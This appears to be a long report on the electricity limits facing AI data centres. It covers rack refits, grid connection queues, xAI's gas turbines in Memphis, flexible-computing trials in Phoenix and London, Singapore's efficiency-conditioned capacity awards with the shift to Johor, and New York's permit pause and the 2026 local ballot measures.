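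An older hall with 1 MW for its racks might hold 100 of them at 10 kW each, but the same power would run only four Rubin racks. The other 96 positions would be empty, and each of the four in use would need 23 times as much power and cooling as a 10 kW rack. The floor would also have to carry more weight at those positions. The IEA notes that one AI rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck.

Fans cannot remove that much heat. 2CRSi says that Rubin needs liquid cooling piped directly to the chips, so an air-cooled hall needs new pipes, pumps and equipment to release the heat outdoors. S&P Global expects operators to change their electrical systems too, moving to direct current at 400 to 800 volts, which wastes less power and needs less copper.

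A hall built for Blackwell is much closer to what Rubin needs, but not identical. Nvidia says Blackwell systems use air for about 20 per cent of their cooling, while Rubin uses liquid for all of it. Manish AI puts the water supplied to GB300 racks at 30–35°C, compared with 45°C for Rubin. The warmer water can reduce the need for chillers, but each Rubin rack gives off more heat, so the pipes and cables behind it have to carry more. Nvidia advises operators to size each rack's wiring and cooling for the chips' maximum power, even if they plan to run them below that.

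A refit also interrupts sales, because a hall earns nothing while it is shut. At Epoch AI's estimated cost of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, a 100 MW site has to earn roughly $70 million a month to break even. An operator may therefore prefer to keep its old chips running as long as they earn more than their electricity costs, and put the new ones in a new building, in which case it needs power for both.

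## Memphis and Phoenix: on-site gas and flexible computing

An operator that puts its new chips in a second building needs power for it, and connecting to the grid usually takes longer than constructing the building. A typical data centre can be running within two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). In Europe's established data-centre hubs, the wait for a connection can reach ten years. Some companies burn gas on site in the meantime, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI did in Memphis. Others offer to use less power when the grid is short of it, an approach a group of companies tested in Phoenix.

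### From request to power

In the United States, a company seeking a grid connection first requests a maximum power draw at a specific site. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new load added and list the equipment that would overload. The company sees what the upgrades would cost and decides whether to continue. If it does, the engineers design the physical link and give a second quote. After the company and the utility sign an agreement, the utility builds the upgrades and only then switches on the supply.

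*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) explains why the queue moves slowly. Joining is nearly free and operators work in order of arrival, so developers file speculative requests and often seek connections for the same project in several places. When a developer drops out, the grid upgrades planned for its project may disappear from the simulation, and engineers may have to study the projects behind it again. By October 2025, data centres totalling 143.5 GW had asked to connect to the main Texas grid, where record demand was 85.9 GW.

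The best statistics cover power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue. The median plant waited 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses power-plant queues as a stand-in for data centres and estimates waits of 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region. Some utilities report waits of 7 to 10 years, according to *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). Equipment adds to the delay. Transformers took less than a year to arrive in 2020 but two to five years by 2024.

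Saving energy over the year does not shorten this queue, because engineers test the site's maximum draw in the grid's worst hour. They normally assume a firm load, which may take its full power at any time. Efficiency helps only if the company asks for fewer megawatts. A substation that 100 MW would overload might handle 50 MW, so chips that do twice the work per watt could bring the same computing online years earlier. But a company with customers waiting has little reason to ask for less. The IEA notes that data centres often request larger connections than they need at first and fill them gradually.

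### Memphis: 140 megawatts in 122 days

xAI opened Colossus, a computing cluster in South Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. At first the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines, Works in Progress reports. Ostrovsky writes that the company brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. It planned to switch to grid power once the utility had upgraded the lines, and to keep its generators for emergencies.

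More efficient chips could not have replaced the turbines, because they would have needed to be 17.5 times as efficient to do the work of 140 MW on 8 MW. At Epoch AI's trend of 40 per cent a year, that would take about eight and a half years.

The speed came partly from running the turbines without air permits. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reports that xAI operated as many as 35 turbines, none with pollution controls, and applied for permits about six months after it began running them. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported at the time that the county health department held that temporary turbines did not need a permit. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, longstanding federal Environmental Protection Agency policy required one.

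In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines, fitted with equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, according to the Tri-State Defender. xAI said in a statement carried by the broadcaster WREG that this would make the plant the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The civil-rights organisation NAACP (2025) and a local group appealed against the permit, saying it would let the turbines run day and night.

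Ostrovsky cites the main evidence of harm, a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME*. They found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines. The timing suggests that the turbines were the cause, but a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out other sources, and the area has a long history of air pollution. The finding does not contradict xAI's statement, which describes equipment the company had yet to install.

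xAI then used the same method across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second cluster, Colossus 2. The state regulator let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. In a court complaint of April 2026, the NAACP counted 27 turbines that xAI had put in between August and December 2025, and argued that they needed a permit.

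In Newkirk and colleagues' model, small gas plants of 10 to 20 MW, using turbines derived from jet engines, produce electricity at 25 to 30 cents per kWh. Larger plants are cheaper, and the largest approach grid prices. Epoch AI's cost model assumes 8.34 cents, so a price of 25 cents would triple the power bill, from about $0.6 million to $1.8 million a year per megawatt. The site's total cost would rise by only 14 per cent, from $8.5 million to $9.7 million. xAI's plant was bigger than the small ones in Newkirk's model, which should have made its power cheaper, but the company's hurry may have raised the cost.

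The IEA finds that off-grid data centres have to overbuild on-site gas by 30 to 70 per cent to get a reliable supply. They have no grid to fall back on when a turbine breaks down, and AI servers' power draw can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second. A 140 MW site therefore needs 182 to 238 MW of turbines, and xAI's 422 MW of turbines could support roughly 250 to 325 MW of demand. Efficiency is worth more off the grid because each megawatt of demand it removes saves 1.3 to 1.7 MW of turbines.

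Few companies can copy xAI quickly, because turbines are scarce. Orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, and Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years for new turbines. They expect rental turbines, which avoid the wait, to run out too. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects for data centres have begun clearing land or building. The agency thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that on-site gas is faster than a grid connection once many companies attempt it.

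### Phoenix: a quarter less power for three hours

On 1 and 3 May 2025, software cut the power use of a computing cluster in Phoenix, Arizona, by 25 per cent for three hours while demand on the local grid peaked. The start-up Emerald AI, which makes the software, ran the trial in an Oracle data centre with Nvidia, the utility Salt River Project and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

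The cluster had 256 chips of an older Nvidia model, the A100. The researchers sorted its jobs by how much delay their users could accept:

| Tier | Slowdown allowed over 3–6 hours | Typical jobs in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Answering users in real time |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% | Some less urgent inference |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% | Adapting an existing model to a new task |
| Flex 3 | Up to 50% | Training |

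The software could lower the chips' power limit, pause a job after saving its progress, or give a job fewer chips. The utilities required it to reduce power gradually over 15 minutes, hold it at the lower level, and restore it without overshooting, because paused jobs that all restart at once could create a new peak. The software met these requirements on both days. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed down more than allowed. One experiment replayed a Californian grid emergency of August 2020, in which the software cut power by 15 per cent and then by another 10.

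However, the cluster drew only about 100 kW at 400 watts per chip, a thousandth of the power of a 100 MW site. Colangelo and colleagues also measured only the chips' power. In Epoch AI's breakdown, chips account for 41 per cent of a site's peak draw, so a 25 per cent cut in their power alone would lower the site's draw by about 10 per cent. The site's draw would fall further if the cooling and the rest of the servers also used less power.

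The result also depends on having enough work that can be delayed. In one of the trial's four mixes of jobs, the Flex 0 jobs occupied 14 of the 32 servers. If all servers drew equal power, the other 18 would have to cut their power by 44 per cent to lower the total by a quarter. A data centre that mostly answers chatbot users would struggle to make that cut.

A later trial in London, reported in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), dealt with some of these weaknesses. It used 96 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, drawing 130 kW, and checked the chips' own readings against meters on the racks. The software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent it 22 events, some without warning. The software met all of the more than 200 power targets, cutting power by 30 per cent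 within 40 seconds in one case and holding cuts of 10 to 40 per cent for two to ten hours. The most important jobs kept almost their full speed, while flexible ones were delayed until demand had fallen.

The London cluster did no live chat either. For that kind of work, Williams and colleagues moved 10 per cent of the requests for a model in Virginia to a cluster in Illinois during a winter peak. Users still get answers this way, but the second site needs spare chips and power at that moment. Emerald AI and Nvidia employees co-wrote the papers on both trials and stand to profit from the idea, although the utilities set the targets.

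### The 76 gigawatts and where they are

Norris and colleagues at Duke estimated how much new load the American grid could take if data centres behaved like this. In 22 grid areas covering 95 per cent of national peak demand, they added a constant new load to every hour and cut it back whenever the total would exceed the peak that planners already prepare for. Together, the areas could take 76 GW if the cuts amounted to 0.25 per cent of the new load's maximum annual consumption, 98 GW at 0.5 per cent and 126 GW at 1 per cent.

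The 0.25 per cent equals about 22 hours a year at full draw, spread over about 85 hours. The average cut is about a quarter, as in Phoenix, and the average event lasts 1.7 hours, shorter than the Phoenix cuts. But in roughly a tenth of those hours the new load would have to fall by more than half, and the London cuts reached only about 40 per cent. Data centres would need batteries, generators or a second site for those hours. Norris and colleagues allow for this by counting any drop in the power a site takes from the grid as a cut.

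The estimate leaves out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start up or change output. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can do without new plants or lines. The spare capacity is also spread across the country, while data centres cluster much more tightly. PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Chicago and includes Virginia, has 13.3 GW of spare capacity, and Texas has 6.5 GW. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, project that fewer than ten regions worldwide will account for nearly two thirds of six large companies' data-centre demand in 2030.

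Two modelling papers show how much the local network matters. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (Fatima and Li, 2026) simulates one data centre on a local distribution network, the lower-voltage lines that serve a town or district. Wu and colleagues simulate, over a year, three large data centres on a long-distance transmission network. Both papers use standard test networks, not real ones.

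| Network | What changes | Extra data-centre capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Local (Fatima and Li) | The data centre shifts work to other hours and uses its batteries | 2.1–5.4% |
| Local (Fatima and Li) | The utility changes its network, mainly by switching power onto other lines | 42.5–45.0% |
| Local (Fatima and Li) | Both | 45.9–50.8% |
| Transmission (Wu and colleagues) | The data centres delay work | 21.3% |
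| Transmission (Wu and colleagues) | The data centres move work between sites | 5.4% |
| Transmission (Wu and colleagues) | Both | 34.4% |

On the local network, the data centre could grow from about 10.5 MW to between 15.3 and 16.0 MW, almost entirely because the utility rerouted power. Flexible computing did little there, probably because a data centre that runs hard all day has few quiet hours to move work into. It did much more on the transmission network, where congestion affects only some places and hours. Fatima and Li stress that the gains they found depend heavily on where the data centre connects. The Duke figure is therefore most believable where a region is short of power plants for a few hours a year, and least where a single line or substation is full.

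### Is power the limit?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that the power shortage will add months, not years, to building times. Epoch AI assumes that American AI will need up to 100 GW by 2030 and thinks that gas, solar and flexible demand can together meet that need. Its main argument is that companies that can afford the chips would pay even triple the usual price for electricity, because chips in leading data centres cost roughly ten times as much as the power.

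*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. According to the newsletter writer ruima, Satya Nadella of Microsoft has said that his company is short of power more than of chips, and that chips would sit idle without powered buildings to put them in. Epoch AI points out that companies that buy power have a reason to complain about it, since they want it to be cheaper.

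The price argument is strong. Tripling Epoch AI's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour gives the 25 cents at the bottom of Newkirk and colleagues' range for small gas plants, and adds only 14 per cent to the cost of a site. The argument about quantities is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that two manufacturers could build more than 200 GW of gas turbines worldwide by 2030. American customers provide 20 to 40 per cent of the manufacturers' revenue, so the American share might be 40 to 80 GW for all uses. Epoch AI also doubts that anyone can know how flexible demand would work at close to 100 GW.

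The two sides are partly answering different questions. A country can have enough power in total while a particular site waits four years for a substation, and more money does not always shorten the wait. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide for 2030. That would be serious for the companies affected, but most of the planned capacity would still arrive on time.

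Newkirk and colleagues estimate the cost of delay by valuing an idle chip at $2.40 an hour, the market rent for an Nvidia H100, a Hopper-generation chip. For a site with 100,000 of these chips, which needs about 131 MW, a month's delay costs $175 million and a year's delay $2.1 billion. The same site's electricity would cost about $76 million a year at 8.34 cents per kWh and a PUE of 1.14, so a month's delay costs more than two years of grid power.

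This changes which power source is cheapest. In western Texas, an off-grid solar plant with batteries would supply the site at 27 cents per kWh, compared with 8.34 cents for grid power, which adds about $170 million a year. Over 25 years, at the 7 per cent discount rate that Newkirk and colleagues use, the extra cost has a present value of about $2 billion, roughly the cost of leaving the chips idle for one year. If the solar plant takes two years to build, it is the better choice wherever a grid connection would take much more than three. In their fuller calculation, solar with batteries is cheapest in 85 per cent of locations in the continental United States and a grid connection in 15 per cent. If companies could build gas plants in three years instead of four, gas would be cheapest in about 35 per cent of locations and solar in 55 per cent.

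These shares depend on generous assumptions about solar, including that companies can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay and can buy direct-current equipment that manufacturers do not yet make at scale. The model also leaves out rented turbines, so it has no option that resembles the Memphis site.

The $2.40 may also overstate the cost of delay because it is the whole rent. A company that has not yet bought its chips, or can use them elsewhere, loses only the profit. With a profit margin of 20 per cent, a month's delay would cost $35 million, which is still more than the cost of five months of electricity.

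By the same measure, flexible computing is very cheap. Losing 0.25 per cent of the site's computing would cost about $5 million a year. Connecting one month sooner would cover more than 30 years of such losses at the full rent, and more than six at the 20 per cent margin. Google has signed flexible-computing agreements in Indiana and Tennessee. PJM proposed that new data centres accept power cuts in emergencies, which would become compulsory if too few volunteered. Data-centre companies objected that the proposal singled them out for worse service, and utilities questioned PJM's authority. The lost computing is too small to explain that resistance. The companies may worry more about promises to their own customers and about who decides when to make cuts.

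An efficiency gain at a connected site is also worth far more than the electricity it saves. If better cooling freed 5 per cent of the power at the 100,000-chip site, the operator could save about $4 million a year on its bill, or run 5,000 more chips and rent them out for about $105 million a year, before the cost of buying them. An operator with customers waiting will add the chips. If new chips doubled the work done per megawatt, the site would gain as much computing as a second site of the same size would provide, without joining the queue for another grid connection.

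A company still waiting for its connection gets none of this. Newkirk and colleagues expect better chips to make its wait more expensive, because each megawatt it lacks could have done more work. As with the value of a megawatt at a connected site, this is true for the first companies to upgrade, but is true for the whole industry only if the price elasticity of demand is above one.

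## Singapore: building permission in exchange for efficiency

Singapore now allows new data centres only from companies that accept efficiency limits. In August 2026 the government awarded 50 MW of new capacity to each of four companies, chosen from more than 20 applicants. Their sites must have a PUE (total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment) of 1.25 or lower and get at least half their power from low-carbon sources.

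### Three years without new approvals

The government controls data-centre building largely through the industrial land it owns. According to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the trade minister's answer to a parliamentary question, the government had approved 14 data centres on that land in five years, with 768 MW of computing equipment, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years. In 2019 it told the industry that it would release no more state land for data centres and allow no new ones on state land already in use.

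Data centres' electricity use kept growing during the pause, probably because companies were still filling buildings approved before it. The communications ministry, MCI (2021), reported that data centres used 2.75 TWh in 2019 and 3.40 TWh in 2020, and that their share of national consumption rose from 5.3 to about 7 per cent.

Singapore's data centres had plenty of room to use more electricity within their existing capacity. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) puts their computing capacity at about 1,000 MW in 2021. The 3.40 TWh they used in 2020 equals an average draw of only about 390 MW, including cooling. A limit on new megawatts caps the most that data centres can draw, but their actual consumption can still rise for years under that cap.

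### Two competitions for megawatts

The pause ended in July 2022, when the Economic Development Board (EDB), which courts investors, and IMDA, the agency for digital industries, invited companies to compete for new capacity. They held a second competition in 2025–26. The rules come from EDB (2022) and EDB's *Launch of second Data Centre* (2025):

| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
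| Winners announced | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |
| PUE at full load | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Computing equipment | Meets best-in-class efficiency standards | Meets a new national standard, SS 715:2025 |
| Green energy | A plan for renewable power and new energy sources | At least 50 per cent from listed sources |

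In May 2024, between the two calls, IMDA published its Green Data Centre Roadmap. The roadmap set out plans to add at least 300 MW to the existing 1.4 GW, and another 200 MW for operators that use green energy, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*. The roadmap also covers existing buildings. Its ten-year targets for all data centres are a PUE of 1.3 or lower at full load and the use of only energy-efficient computing equipment, according to Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Green Data Centre Roadmap* (2024).

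Applicants must meet the efficiency limits to compete, but EDB and IMDA also judge what each proposal would do for Singapore's economy and its role as a digital hub. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* credits the first winners with expanding submarine cables and linking their Singapore sites to data centres abroad. EDB's announcements give no PUE for any winner, so outsiders cannot tell whether the most efficient applicants won. The first call's limits may not have excluded many companies. Data Center Dynamics' *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers* called many of the limits "hardly new" and noted that new buildings increasingly had the required certificate, the top "Platinum" level of Singapore's Green Mark scheme.

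Companies that promise exceptional benefits to Singapore can also bypass the competition by applying under a separate scheme. EDB's launch document gives no PUE limit for that scheme.

### What the megawatt ceiling fixes

How a lower PUE affects total power depends on which megawatts the government counts. For a 50 MW award:

| What the 50 MW covers | PUE | Computing equipment | Total draw at full load |
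|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment only | 1.30 | 50 MW | 65 MW |
| Computing equipment only | 1.25 | 50 MW | 62.5 MW |
| The whole site | 1.30 | 38.5 MW | 50 MW |
| The whole site | 1.25 | 40 MW | 50 MW |

If the award covers only computing equipment, a lower PUE saves electricity. If it covers the whole site, the operator uses the gain to install more chips and saves no electricity. EDB's documents refer only to "capacity", but the trade ministry measured its earlier approvals by their computing equipment, and the research firm BMI's *Singapore Green Data Centre Roadmap Unlikely To Preserve Its Leadership* (2024) describes the 300 MW in the same way. The award therefore probably covers only computing equipment, as in the upper rows. Tightening the PUE limit from 1.3 to 1.25 would then save 10 MW across the second call's 200 MW, or about 4 per cent of total site power.

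More efficient chips save no electricity at a site whose operator has customers waiting. More than 20 applicants competed for four places, so the winners probably have customers waiting. Better chips should therefore let them do more computing under the same power limit, a rebound close to 100 per cent.

The ceiling can be raised, however. Singapore went from approving no new data centres to awarding 280 MW of capacity, which could draw about 354 MW at the PUE limits. *Singapore picks four operators to boost data centre capacity by 200MW* (Siew, 2026) reports that the new data-centre park on Jurong Island, an industrial area off the mainland, could support up to 700 MW. If the government would otherwise have kept the pause, the efficiency conditions made the extra consumption possible. More likely, it would have ended the pause anyway to attract AI investment, and the conditions made the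 decision easier to defend. Ministers gave no figure when asked what share of national electricity data centres would use after the expansion. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025) says only that the growth fits the government's projection that emissions will peak in 2028.

### What a PUE limit misses

A PUE limit covers the building but not the efficiency of the computers inside it. Suppose one site has a PUE of 1.25 and uses 1 megawatt-hour of computing electricity for a job. Another has a PUE of 1.4, but its newer chips need half as much electricity for the same job. The first site uses 1.25 megawatt-hours in total and the other uses 0.7, but only the first would qualify for the second call.

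PUE can get worse when an operator saves electricity, because cooling and power equipment run less efficiently at part load. BCA and IMDA's *Green Mark for Existing Data Centres* (2019) allows for this by setting looser limits at lower loads. For the Platinum rating, the limit was 1.39 at full load, 1.49 at half load and 1.55 at quarter load. If a site that exactly met these limits cut its computing load from 10 MW (full load) to 5 MW while doing the same work, its total draw would fall from 13.9 to 7.5 MW, but its PUE would worsen from 1.39 to 1.49.

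Singapore sets its PUE limits at full load, which data centres rarely reach. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) write in *Decarbonising digital infrastructure and urban sustainability in the case of data centres* that most run at 70 to 80 per cent of capacity, so a site designed for a PUE of 1.25 will usually do worse in practice. They add that the Green Mark scheme now requires operators to disclose their PUE at different loads.

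The second call's rule on computing equipment could save more electricity than the tighter PUE limit. IMDA's *Green Data Centre (DC) Roadmap* says SS 715:2025 aims to cut the electricity used by that equipment by at least 30 per cent, partly by running it at higher temperatures. On 200 MW of equipment, a 30 per cent cut would save 60 MW before cooling, six times the saving from the PUE limit. But the standard does not guarantee that saving. An operator allowed 50 MW for computing equipment can use the power it saves to run more servers. Companies such as Equinix also rent halls to customers who often bring their own machines, so they have to persuade those customers to comply. A government grant helps customers pay for efficient equipment, but it is capped at S$30,000 per company, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces new benchmark for data centre IT equipment*.

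### Cooling in the tropics

Singapore's heat and humidity limit how far PUE can fall. Operators in London or Dublin can use cool outside air for much of the year, while Singapore's have to run cooling equipment all the time. At a PUE of 1.25, overhead takes 20 per cent of a site's electricity, compared with 9 per cent at the 1.1 that the largest operators reach elsewhere. For 200 MW of computing equipment, the difference in overhead is 30 MW.

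Keeping data halls warmer is a cheap way to save energy. Liu and colleagues report that operators usually cool them to 18–22°C, and that a Singapore standard for tropical data centres supports raising this to 24–31°C. Operators resisted at first because they feared equipment failures.

Liquid cooling is the other main remedy, and both groups of winners promised to use it. According to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026), it can cut a data centre's energy use by more than 30 per cent compared with air cooling. An efficient building could not save that much from overhead alone, since removing all the overhead at a PUE of 1.39 would save only 28 per cent. The figure must come from less efficient buildings or include savings inside the servers, such as their fans.

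### Johor and Batam

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had almost no data centres in 2020. By 2024 it had 397 MW of capacity, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a regional economic research body. The latest count by the property consultancy Knight Frank is 1,110 MW in Johor and 1,118 MW in Singapore, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

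Liu and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and found that some operators had moved planned expansions from Singapore to Johor or Batam, a nearby Indonesian island. They give no capacity for Batam, so the size of the shift there is unclear.

By a rough estimate, Singapore would have approved about 1,075 MW from 2020 to 2026 if it had continued at 154 MW a year, its average for the five years counted in 2021. Its two calls awarded 280 MW. The difference of about 800 MW equals some 70 per cent of Johor's current capacity.

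The true share is probably lower. AMRO says Singapore's ban "helped boost" investment in Johor but also lists cheap electricity, ample water, spare generating capacity, tax breaks and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. More than half of Johor's data centres are larger than 100 MW, which would be hard to fit into Singapore under any policy. Johor's capacity also nearly tripled after 2024, during the worldwide AI boom. But Singapore was still rationing capacity then, and AMRO thinks Singapore's green conditions suit small operators better than the big cloud companies.

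Displacement makes national energy figures misleading. Suppose Singapore turns away 100 MW of computing equipment and the company installs it in Johor instead. At full load and a PUE of 1.25 in either place, this lowers Singapore's electricity use by 1.1 TWh a year and raises Malaysia's by the same amount, so the region saves nothing. If the Johor building has a PUE of 1.35, the region uses an extra 88 GWh a year. That gap is realistic if Johor's buildings are typical of the region, since MCI said in 2021 that Singapore's data centres had PUEs 5 to 10 per cent better than others in Asia-Pacific. New buildings in Johor may well be better than that average, but they operate in the same climate.

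The savings from Singapore's rules are small compared with this shift. If the 280 MW had gone into buildings at the 2019 Platinum limit of 1.39, those buildings would draw about 35 MW more at full load than the two calls allow. Emissions may also have risen, because Singapore's grid runs almost entirely on gas, while Wood Mackenzie's *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035* says Johor's power plants burn mostly gas and coal.

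Less data-centre electricity demand has moved to Malaysia so far than contracts suggest. The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres drew 1.05 GW in the first quarter of 2026, 117 per cent more than a year earlier, under contracts that allow 4.5 GW. At that rate they would use 9.2 TWh a year, nearly three times what Singapore's data centres used in 2020.

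### Was the bargain worth it?

An MP asked in parliament which efficiency breakthroughs Singapore's companies and researchers had made during the three-year pause, and whether anyone was using them at scale. MCI (2024) defended the policy, saying the government had used the pause to work out how the industry could grow within its climate commitments. The ministry pointed to the tropical standard, the roadmap and the commitments of the first four winners, but named no new technology.

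The bids support the government's case better. It tightened the PUE limit, added a national standard for computing equipment and required at least 50 per cent green energy, yet still received more than 20 proposals, as it had the first time. All four winners promised more green energy than the minimum, but it is uncertain whether they can deliver it. The accepted sources include hydrogen, ammonia and biomethane, and Liu and colleagues rate hydrogen as a low-maturity technology that needs substantial time before it can supply data centres reliably.

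Critics say that Singapore gave up investment and its regional lead. BMI predicted in 2024 that the roadmap would not preserve that lead, and Johor has since caught up. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, puts Johor's gain from the moratorium at $35 billion. Singapore's loss is smaller than that, because much of the spending on a data centre goes to imported equipment. AMRO estimates that Malaysia keeps only about 30 per cent of the value added from building data centres for this reason, and that a typical site has 30 to 50 permanent jobs.

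Liu and colleagues object instead that the rules do nothing about "uncurbed demand" for data-centre services. They also found little guidance or incentive for upgrading existing buildings, many of which will run for another 15 to 20 years. Those buildings may offer the largest savings. Cutting PUE from 1.5 to 1.3 for 1,000 MW of existing equipment, for instance, would save 200 MW at full load. The roadmap sets a target for those buildings, but the government can't enforce it by withholding a permit they already have.

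Johor now sets its own conditions. AMRO says officials rejected about 30 per cent of applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. The state has since banned the most water-intensive designs. The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output* reports that a committee now checks each project's water, power and cooling efficiency before the company may apply for planning permission.

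Despite these checks, residents of Iskandar Puteri, in southern Johor, protested in February 2026 against a 300 MW data centre under construction. Some complained of low water pressure, though the operator, ZDATA, said its site was not the cause. One resident told Reuters he had bought his house for the hills behind it, which the builders had since levelled.

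## New York and the November 2026 ballots: local refusal of data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. Four months earlier, New York had become the first state to pause permits for large sites. Singapore's government sets efficiency conditions, but most American limits concern how much power or water a site uses, or whether it can be built.

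### How a site gets permission

Cities, towns and counties use zoning to set what owners may build in each district. If the zoning allows data centres "by right", an official only checks the plans against the rules. Otherwise the developer must request rezoning or apply for a special permit. Officials normally hold a public hearing on these requests and have discretion to refuse them or attach conditions.

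Some states also require an environmental review. California used to exempt certain data centres, but a law signed in September 2026 ended the exemption, according to Mondaq's *California's Governor Signs Nation's "Most Comprehensive" Data Center Laws* (2026). Every project there now needs at least an initial study, even where local zoning allows data centres by right.

A site may then need state permits for air pollution, wetlands or stormwater, and it needs a water supply and a grid connection. Opponents can intervene at most of these points. They can speak at the hearing, press the council for a moratorium, or collect signatures to put a ban to a public vote. They can also seek limits on public funding. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 per cent of voters supported requiring public approval for large tax-funded development districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot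 measures, 2026* (2026).

### New York's pause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It covers data centres that use, or could use, 50 MW or more, and exempts those that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) reports that requests for nearly 12 GW are waiting for a grid connection in the state, more than 8 GW of which arrived in 2025.

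Under the order, the state's environmental department must hold every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand such a site, unless the application was already complete. The Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, must write an environmental impact statement on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service submits the final statement. Hochul calls this a one-year moratorium, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the statement.

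The order is also narrower than a building ban, because towns can still issue local permits and a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead.

The two sides also disagree about the review. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) lists water supplies, air quality, noise and public health among the subjects in the draft plan of 17 September. According to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), Earthjustice and 23 other groups replied that the plan mostly covers how data centres connect to the grid and could miss the effects residents care about.

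The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June. It would pause state permits for data centres of 20 MW or more for a year and require data centres to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. It would also set energy-efficiency goals, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, prefers the governor's order. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, and by late November she had done neither.

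Davis Polk suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 MW, and more efficient chips are one way to do that. A company that would need 90 MW on its old chips could do the same computing with 45 MW on chips that are twice as efficient, and avoid the pause. Splitting a larger project across adjoining plots would not avoid it, because the order counts neighbouring sites as one.

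Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for smaller projects, of 20 to 30 MW, while their gigawatt sites face delays. In New York, the governor's order would not cover projects of that size, but the legislature's bill would.

### What the ballot measures say

The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* attributes the count of 41 to CNBC and Ballotpedia and reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Other trackers give somewhat different totals. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters sided against data centres and that citizens' petitions had started more than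 half of the measures.

The measures ranged from permanent bans to advisory votes. Caps on electrical demand were the most common, typically at 25 MW, and some other measures lasted only 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ballotpedia describes a proposed statewide initiative in Ohio as a ban on building data centres with "an aggregate power demand exceeding 25 megawatts".

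The word "aggregate" suggests that the cap covers cooling as well as computing. If so, a 25 MW site could run 23 MW of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.08, but only 18 MW at 1.40. Better chips would let the operator do more work with either amount, but the cap would still rule out a large AI campus.

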